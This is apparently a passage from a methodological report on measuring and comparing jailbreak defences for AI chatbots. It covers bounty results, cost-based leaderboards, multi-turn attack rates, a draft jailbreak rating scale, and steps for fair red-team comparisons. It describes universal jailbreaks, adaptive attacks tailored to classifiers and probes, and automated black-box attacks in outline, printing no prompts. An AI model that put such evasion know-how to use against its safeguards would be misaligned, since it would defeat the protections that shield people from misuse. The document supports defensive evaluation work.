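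The reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. A rate of 0.05% is almost seven-eighths lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% of traffic refused by the version of the original design that people attacked in the new study. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none exists.

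### Does this settle the doubt about probes?

The 2025 probe study warned that direct attacks might do relatively more damage to a probe than to a separate classifier. In the production system, a probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage. Red-teamers found only one high-risk attack in 1,736 hours. This partly addresses the concern, because it suggests that people could not easily learn by trial and error to keep the probe's score low and so avoid the second stage.

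But the participants attacked the whole system, so their failures don't show how much the probe contributed. The model's own training stopped some attempts. When an exchange reached the second stage, the system combined the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the separate classifier, so either score could offset an error in the other.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two separate classifiers on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The attack success rate was about 1.4% for the probe, lower than for the smaller classifier and nearly as low as for the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. The researchers chose the combination weights on the same data they used for scoring, which inflates the result slightly, but equal weights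 did almost as well.

These 7,000 exchanges can't show whether an attack aimed at the probe would also fool the separate classifier. No one in the study optimised an attack against the probe's own score, as Derya and Sunar did with JBShield. The study therefore gives good evidence that a probe can serve as the first stage of a deployed defence against people with chat access, but it doesn't show whether probes or separate classifiers better resist attacks aimed directly at them.

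Two other findings are reasons for caution about layered classifiers in general. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that layered filters which had stopped ordinary attacks did worse against an attack designed for layered defences. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues reported an automated black-box attack that produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, using accounts exempt from bans. The Anthropic classifiers tested were those protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic began trialling the probe-based system on live traffic only in December, so the result is probably weak evidence about the newer design.

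This result may not hold for ordinary attackers, who are not exempt from bans. Davies and colleagues expect that repeated flags would get a standard account closed, and they recommend that providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one. A test on ordinary accounts measures the provider's monitoring as well as its classifier, so one company's results from such a test are hard to compare with another's from a test that exempted attackers from bans.

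### Cost as a common measure

Anthropic's figures for hours and queries come from its own recruits and questions, so they can't be compared with another company's. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, tried to compare several companies' models by the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, split equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and ran the rest only if it did well. They counted an attack as universal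 if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

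Cost can separate defences that all fail eventually, which a worst-case success rate can't do, and it is easy to relate to what an attacker could afford. Time can serve the same purpose. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Davies reported that testers broke every system, but that the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The attack success rate would not have shown that improvement, because it would have been 100% both times.

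The $14,200 is easy to misread as the amount FAR.AI spent, or as the price of breaking Claude. It is a statistical lower bound on the cost of one kind of search. Suppose a share p of all the attacks in the pool would be universal jailbreaks against some model. The probability that a random sample of n attacks contains none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, the chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 attempts is about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 0.3%, and that a random search would need more than 330 attempts on average to find a success. Multiplying this number by the cost of an attempt gives a minimum expected cost. Timm and colleagues use a more elaborate calculation that also corrects for near-duplicate attacks, but both bounds apply only to someone who draws attacks at random from the same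 pool as the tester.

Attackers draw on different pools of attacks, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro depended heavily on who was searching. The expert's attacks used the same techniques as the random ones, but 77% of them were universal jailbreaks against Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. If every attempt cost the same, some experience would cut the cost of the search to about a twelfth for Grok and a twenty-sixth for Gemini, not counting the expert's time.

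All the models faced the same 1,500 attacks, which were non-adaptive in the terms used here because none was optimised for a particular model. The researchers left out methods that search against the live target, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on every model and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI has only a lower bound for those models.

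The test is therefore much more informative about the models that failed. Someone with FAR.AI's toolkit can break Grok 4.5 for about $58, and no later experiment can overturn that finding for the version tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that surviving the test does not prove a model is safe. The leaderboard gives good reason to prefer both models to Grok and Gemini against attackers who combine known techniques, but no reason to prefer one of the two to the other. The same order is likely against attackers who study a particular classifier, but the leaderboard did not test this.

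Some features of the measure could distort even a comparison on fixed attacks. If a provider charges more per query, a search costs more, although the safeguards are no better. And since the leaderboard measures robustness by cost alone, a model that refused every question about chemistry would do very well in that domain. (Timm and colleagues also calculated the costs in other ways, which changed the amounts but not the order of the models.)

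The automated judge missed many successful responses, so the counts are probably too low. Compared with human labels for 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and not counted as universal. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes, even a perfect attack would have scored 67%.

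The errors can't be quite that even, because ten expert attacks on the older Grok 4.3 passed the 75% mark in biology. Most of the errors were probably on borderline answers. Still, no attack on Grok 4.5 passed the mark in biology. Readers should be cautious about concluding that its safeguards are sound there, because they failed so often in the other four domains.

### One message or a conversation

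FAR.AI's attacks could include a follow-up message, but its text was fixed in advance. A person usually reads the reply and chooses the next message accordingly. In 2026, the technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies in both ways, with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* gives these attack success rates:

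| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | Not given | 88% |

The Claude models did best with single messages, and Nova 2 Lite did best in conversations. For more than half the models, the single-message and conversation rates differed by at least 15 percentage points. Someone who chose a model by its single-message score might therefore greatly overestimate how well it resists persistent attackers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a tracker from the testing company Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

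Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than with single messages. An attacker who may send several messages can always stop after the first, so on the same requests and with equally good attacks, the success rate in conversations can't be lower. The two tests must therefore have differed in something besides the number of messages, such as the requests or the techniques. This difference may also explain part of the increase for other models.

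The order of the top models is also uncertain. The 1,400 conversations included about 95 for each model, so if each conversation counts once, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The difference between 8% for Nova 2 Lite and 11% for the best Claude model could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between either of them and Gemini 3 Pro.

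Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, roughly halved the attack success rate in conversations with Grok 4.1 Fast, a drop of more than 40 points. That is larger than the difference between many of the models, so a comparison that names the model but not its reasoning setting is incomplete. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level, which it considers the most robust.

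Cisco's figures don't isolate the effect of a classifier. Companies that build products on these models often add their own filters, and Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told Help Net Security that such layers reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Measuring how much they reduce it in a conversation would require a separate test with the filter on and off.

### A rating for jailbreaks

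Rating the jailbreaks that people find is another way to make results from different companies comparable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the framework is meant to provide a common method for judging how serious an attack on a model's cybersecurity safeguards is. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale when it re-released Claude Fable 5 after a temporary withdrawal.

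The Forum's draft resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in software. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbroken model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A 3 means that it performs about as well as a model with no safeguards.
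- **Capability scope:** whether the jailbreak works for one specific task or, without redesign, for unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
- **Ease of deployment:** whether using it takes expert guidance at every step or almost no skill.
- **Ease of discovery:** whether finding it takes great expense or special access, or anyone can look it up.

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

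A shared scale would help a company decide which reported jailbreak to fix first, and would let two companies describe their jailbreaks in the same terms. It would be less useful for comparing defences. Suppose one company has a weak model with no filter, and anyone can jailbreak it in a minute. If the model can do nothing that existing hacking tools can't, the capability gain is 0, although the safeguards failed completely. Suppose another company has a very capable model with a strong classifier, and an expert team jailbreaks it after months of work. The capability gain may be 3, even though the defence was much harder to beat.

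Ease of discovery is the score that comes closest to measuring a defence's strength, but it applies only once somebody has found a jailbreak. It does not reflect 1,700 hours of attacks that found no universal jailbreak, and a company that invites more people to attack its system will probably have more jailbreaks to rate. The baseline for capability gain rises as AI systems and hacking tools improve, so the same jailbreak could get a lower score in 2028 than in 2026 even if the defence stayed the same.

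Counting published jailbreaks would be no better a way to compare systems, because many jailbreaks may never be published. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe researchers who face different reporting channels at each company, confidentiality agreements that prevent publication, and usage policies that forbid the testing itself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper writes partly from personal experience, so both have an interest in easier disclosure. But if they are right, the number of published jailbreaks for a system depends partly on how its developer treats the people who report them.

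## How to run and report a fair comparison of defences

A fair comparison tests every defence under the same conditions and with the same amount of attacker effort, but lets the attacker use that effort differently against each one. No published guide covers the whole procedure for jailbreak defences, but most of the steps come from research on image classifiers, re-examinations of published defences, or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards.

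### Settle the conditions first

Evaluators need to define the threat model before they run any attacks. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) advises developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide to testing image classifiers, explains that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, if a developer claims only that a classifier "stops jailbreaks", the developer can dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic, while a critic can call the claim false because anyone able to edit the weights will get through.

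*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how specific a threat model can be. Its attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers prioritise realistic threat models and test against clear product safety specifications before abstract ethical principles.

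The 2019 guide recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Developers may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if they can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. The neutral task in MELON's second run meets the first condition, because anyone can write another. A trained classifier's weights fit the two conditions less well, since replacing them means retraining, and users learn something about the classifier from every block. Testers can still withhold the weights if real attackers would not have them, but they should then withhold them for every defence that doesn't use a public classifier.

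All the defences should protect the same model at the same settings, because the ranking of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested changed with the model they protected. Testers who quote a rival's published result instead of running a new test should quote the worst result that anyone has since obtained. According to the 2019 guide, if designers claimed 99% accuracy under attack and later researchers reduced it to 80%, the 99% figure is wrong.

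### Set every classifier to the same false positive rate

Unequal false positive rates can produce a false winner without any difference in the attacks. Suppose that two filters give each text a score, and that the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless texts average 0 on both filters. Attacks average 3 on filter A and 2.5 on filter B, so A separates the two groups better. The share of attacks that gets through depends on the threshold:

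| False positive rate | Attacks that pass filter A | Attacks that pass filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 72% |
| 1% | 25% | 43% |
| 5% | 9% | 20% |

A is better in every row. But if A's developer chose a false positive rate of 0.1% and B's chose 5%, the published figures would be 54% for A and 20% for B. B would look far stronger only because its developer let it block fifty times as many harmless texts.

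For defences that reject inputs, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting how performance on ordinary inputs changes with the threshold. Two such curves are comparable only at the same point, so a fair comparison also matches the rate at which the defences wrongly reject ordinary inputs, though the paper does not recommend this step. Bryniarski and colleagues fixed this rate at 5% for image detectors, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fixed it at 0.1% for chatbot classifiers. Repeating the comparison at a second rate, if possible, is useful because the curves of two classifiers can cross.

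Setting defences to the same low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless text. A filter that flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts could still have a true rate of about 0.3%. If it flags 10 out of 10,000, the estimate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The kind of text also matters. Google's probes, for example, flagged far more long harmless prompts than short ones. Testers should therefore use traffic like the product's own, set the thresholds on one sample and confirm them on another.

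Safety training has no threshold to adjust, but a retrained model refuses some harmless requests that the original would have answered. Testers can measure the share of harmless requests this affects. If it is 0.5%, they can set each classifier's threshold to block 0.5% of the same requests.

### Attack each defence in two ways

Running the same set of attacks unchanged on every defence takes little effort and quickly exposes the weakest ones. The 2019 guide warns against filling the set with near-copies of one attack, or using only attacks that a defence was trained on. An attack that adapts, such as IHO, also belongs in the set, provided it runs against the complete system rather than the bare model.

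Each defence then needs an attack of its own. Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks for thirteen image defences. For each defence, they read the paper and the source code, listed reasons why it might fail, tested these ideas and revised the attack whenever it failed. Their attacks were always simpler than those of the defence's designers. They added complexity only when a simple attack failed, since it is easier to find out why a simple attack isn't working. In a complicated defence, they looked for the one or two components that the rest depended on.

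They also insist on a *consistent* objective, meaning that a better score must bring the attack closer to success. Suppose a probe blocks a prompt when any short stretch of it scores above the threshold. An attack that minimises the average score over the whole prompt could leave one stretch above the threshold and be blocked, even if its search found the lowest possible average.

The attack must target the whole defence, including any classifier. An attack designed for one classifier is no longer adaptive when reused unchanged on another. Tramèr and colleagues found that such reuse was common in papers that claimed to have tested adaptively.

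Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies also give human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system. Whoever the attackers are, they should have the same access, number of queries, computation and hours against each defence. Testers can then replay every successful prompt on the other defences, which takes little effort and may reveal a weakness that several share.

Account bans make it harder to keep attack budgets equal, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time attacking. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring attack time and the time needed to replace an account separately. In the main test, nobody is banned, but the organisers tell red-teamers when they would have been and add a time penalty for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which sets the penalty. If someone finds a jailbreak in 10 hours with three bans,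 and a new account takes 4 hours, the total is 22 hours.

### Count and judge the results in the same way

Testers count a defence as having failed on a request if any of the attacks succeeded, and they allow the same number of tries against each defence. They should also use the same judge throughout, but that isn't enough, because the ranking can depend on which judge they choose. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, reversing the order.

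They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system. With one try per request, the success rate that a judge reports is on average

reported rate = t · α + f · (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If people label a random sample of responses from each defence, without knowing which defence produced them, testers can estimate t and f and solve for the true rate:

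α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

In the earlier example, two systems with a true rate of 50% appear to have rates of 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both. It follows that t and f are 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The formula then gives (46 − 16)/60 and (60 − 30)/60, both equal to 50%. The formula doesn't apply directly when there are many tries per request, and it is then safer to have people check the responses that the judge counted as successes.

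The report should plot attack success against the budget, with a margin of error. Clymer and colleagues plot the number of harmful requests fulfilled against hours of work, with one curve for each red-teamer. The report should also describe the attacks that failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers usually present only the final, successful attack, so readers can't learn how the researchers found it or what else they tried. In a comparison, a record of failed attacks is the best evidence that the researchers seriously tried to break each defence.

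### How to recognise a weak attack

If a tailored attack rarely succeeds, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. Three checks, adapted from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, help to tell which.

**A fair comparison includes a control run with the classifier off.** The whole attack, rerun from scratch on the same model, should then succeed on most requests. If it doesn't, a low success rate with the classifier on is no evidence that the classifier works, because the attack can't get the model to comply even without it. For safety training, the equivalent control is to attack the model from before that training.

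Replaying the old prompts with the classifier off is a different test from running a fresh search with it off. If the fresh search succeeds but the old prompts fail, evading the classifier has made the prompts worse at getting an answer. That may be a real strength of the defence, or the search may have put too much weight on evasion. To learn more, testers can loosen the classifier's threshold in steps. The success rate should rise towards the rate with no classifier. If it hardly changes until the classifier is off, the search is probably getting no useful feedback.

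**Increasing the budget.** When any success counts, extra tries can't lower the success rate, so the shape of the curve of success against budget matters more than its direction. A curve that stays low and flat suggests that the search is stuck. If it is still rising at the end, the attack had not finished, and the final figure is only the success rate at that budget. For images, the guide suggests doubling the number of search steps and confirming that success no longer increases, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

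A jailbreak curve may never level off, because repeated tries alone produce some successes. Testers should therefore also plot the results of sending the undisguised request repeatedly, a baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. An attack whose curve rises no faster than this baseline is no better than repeating the request.

**Comparisons should include attackers with more knowledge.** A better-informed attack should do at least as well as a less informed one, as the search attack on MELON did. If it does worse, it is probably optimising a misleading objective.

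The check works best request by request, because an informed attack can do better on average and still miss requests on which a cruder attack succeeded. Those requests are a good place to look for the fault, and a new search can usefully start from the cruder attack's prompts.

The guide also suggests trying a new attack on a defence that others have already broken, or on one with a deliberate flaw. An attack that fails there is faulty, but an attack can pass every check and still be weak. The guide warns that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy its whole checklist, and advises against following it mechanically.

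### Three defences compared

In this invented example, a company is choosing whether to protect a chatbot with a separate filter, an activation probe, or further safety training with no classifier. The threat model is an outsider with chat access who has read a description of the defence. The extra training makes the chatbot refuse another 0.5% of harmless requests, so the company sets the filter and the probe to block 0.5% each.

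The comparison uses 200 harmful requests. On each defence, the shared attacks may use 1,000 queries per request, and a tailored attack may use another 1,000 after 40 hours of expert design. With no defence, the shared attacks succeed on 85% of requests.

The first tailored attack on the probe succeeded on 10% of requests after 100 queries and 11% after 1,000, which made the probe look like a clear winner. But the curve was almost flat, and a fresh run with the probe switched off succeeded on only 30% of requests, far below the 85% that the shared attacks had reached on the same model. The attack was failing against the model, not the probe. The testers used their remaining hours to redesign it, and the new version reached 80% with the probe off and 24% with it on. The final results were:

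| Defence | Extra harmless requests refused | Shared attacks | Tailored, 100 queries | Tailored, 1,000 queries | Any attack | Sentence the row justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filter | 0.5% | 6% | 22% | 41% | 42% | It stops most copied attacks, but an informed attacker gets at least 42% of requests answered, and more with a larger budget. |
| Activation probe | 0.5% | 9% | 15% | 24% | 26% | The best attacks found within the budget got 26% of requests answered, and better ones may exist. |
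| Safety training alone | 0.5% | 30% | 44% | 47% | 58% | Copied attacks already succeed on 30% of requests, and 58% is probably too low for an informed attacker. |

The last row is marked "probably too low" because the tailored attack on safety training fails two of the checks. It gained little from ten times as many queries, and it failed on 22 requests where the shared attacks succeeded.

Under the shared attacks, 12 requests succeeded against the filter and 18 against the probe, a difference that chance could easily explain. With all attacks counted, 84 succeeded against the filter and 52 against the probe. Since both defences faced the same 200 requests, the testers can compare them request by request. Suppose that 50 requests succeeded only against the filter and 18 only against the probe. The attack success rate is then 16 percentage points higher against the filter, with a 95% interval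 from about 8 to 24.

That interval covers only the element of chance in which requests were in the test. No formula can account for the possibility that the attack on the probe was worse than the attack on the filter. Ideally, the company would have a second team spend extra time attacking only the probe, because a better attack there could change the winner, while a better attack on safety training would only confirm its last place. This breaks the rule of equal effort, but it does no harm, because a probe that still does better after a longer attack is stronger evidence for ranking it first. If the probe's losses rise to the filter's level, the filter needs the same extra attack before anyone can rank the two.

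The company could then report that the probe let through fewer harmful requests than the filter when both had a false positive rate of 0.5% and the attackers were outsiders with this access and budget. This result would not cover attackers who have the probe's weights.

### What testers cannot make equal

Red-teamers differ in skill, so spending equal hours on each defence doesn't ensure equally good attacks. If one expert attacks the filter and another attacks the probe, the result may reflect the experts more than the defences. It helps if every red-teamer attacks every defence, in an order that varies between people so that what they learn along the way doesn't consistently favour or hurt any one defence. Plotting a separate curve for each red-teamer then shows how much the results depend on the person.

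Testers also have less time than real attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for reducing severe risks from advanced AI, suggests compensating by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds. In a comparison, the red team must have the same advantages against every defence. If thresholds are loosened, all the classifiers should also share a new false positive rate, because otherwise the wrong defence can again appear best.

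An unfamiliar defence tends to get a weaker attack. Researchers have years of experience with filters and ready-made tools for attacking them, but may have neither for a new kind of probe. They may also spend much of their time getting the defence to run. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that the team that re-examined the ICLR 2018 image defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. The time limit should therefore start only once testers have a working copy, and designers can help by releasing their code and trained models. It may also be fairer to replace the fixed limit with one based on progress, so that testers continue with each defence until, say, ten more hours bring no new successes.

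Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence's designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand. But designers have an incentive to stop when an attack fails, and to try harder to break rival defences when comparing them with their own. They may also miss the same attacks in testing that they missed when designing the defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore recommends a red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, and AISI recommends that third parties gather the evidence or at least assess it. But outside checks of published work are rare. The 2019 guide estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-examined earlier defences.

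Disclosure is harder for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers, because a working jailbreak for a deployed chatbot might do harm, while an altered photograph does little. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, then released the code for every attack, which let anyone check the results. Nasr and colleagues released no code, although they argue that keeping jailbreak methods secret would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would go on trusting weak defences.

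AISI suggests sharing the full case for a safeguard with relevant third parties and publishing a redacted version. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the rules for disclosing ordinary software flaws could be adapted to AI safeguards. For a comparison of defences, testers could publish which attacks succeeded on which requests, with the budgets and the human labels, and give the attack prompts only to the developers and an independent checker. Readers could then recalculate every success rate, but would have to rely on the checker to judge whether the attacks were well designed.

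### When a fixed set of prompts is the right test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says non-adaptive tests are "of very limited utility" and sees no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. That standard is reasonable for a paper that claims general robustness, but too strict for a company whose users mostly paste in jailbreaks they found online. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, yet still think filters are worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. A fixed set of prompts measures that benefit directly, and AISI lists such tests among the kinds of evidence a developer can collect.

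In the invented comparison, the choice between the filter and the probe depends on how many attackers tailor their attacks. Let q be that share, and suppose that everyone else copies the shared attacks. The success rates, averaged over all attackers, are then

filter: 6% · (1 − q) + 42% · q

probe: 9% · (1 − q) + 26% · q

The two defences fail equally often when q, the share of attackers who tailor their attacks, is about 16%. Below that, the filter fails on fewer requests overall, although its three-point advantage on copied attacks could be due to chance.

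This calculation counts all successes equally, but the few people who can design an attack may also be the ones who can do the most harm with the answer. It also assumes that copied attacks stay the same. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, the red team continues after release and watches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, as real users would. Once an expert posts a working attack on the filter, a novice can copy it, and the filter's 6% no longer applies even to unskilled attackers. A fixed set of prompts is therefore a fair test of unskilled attackers only while it contains the jailbreaks in circulation.
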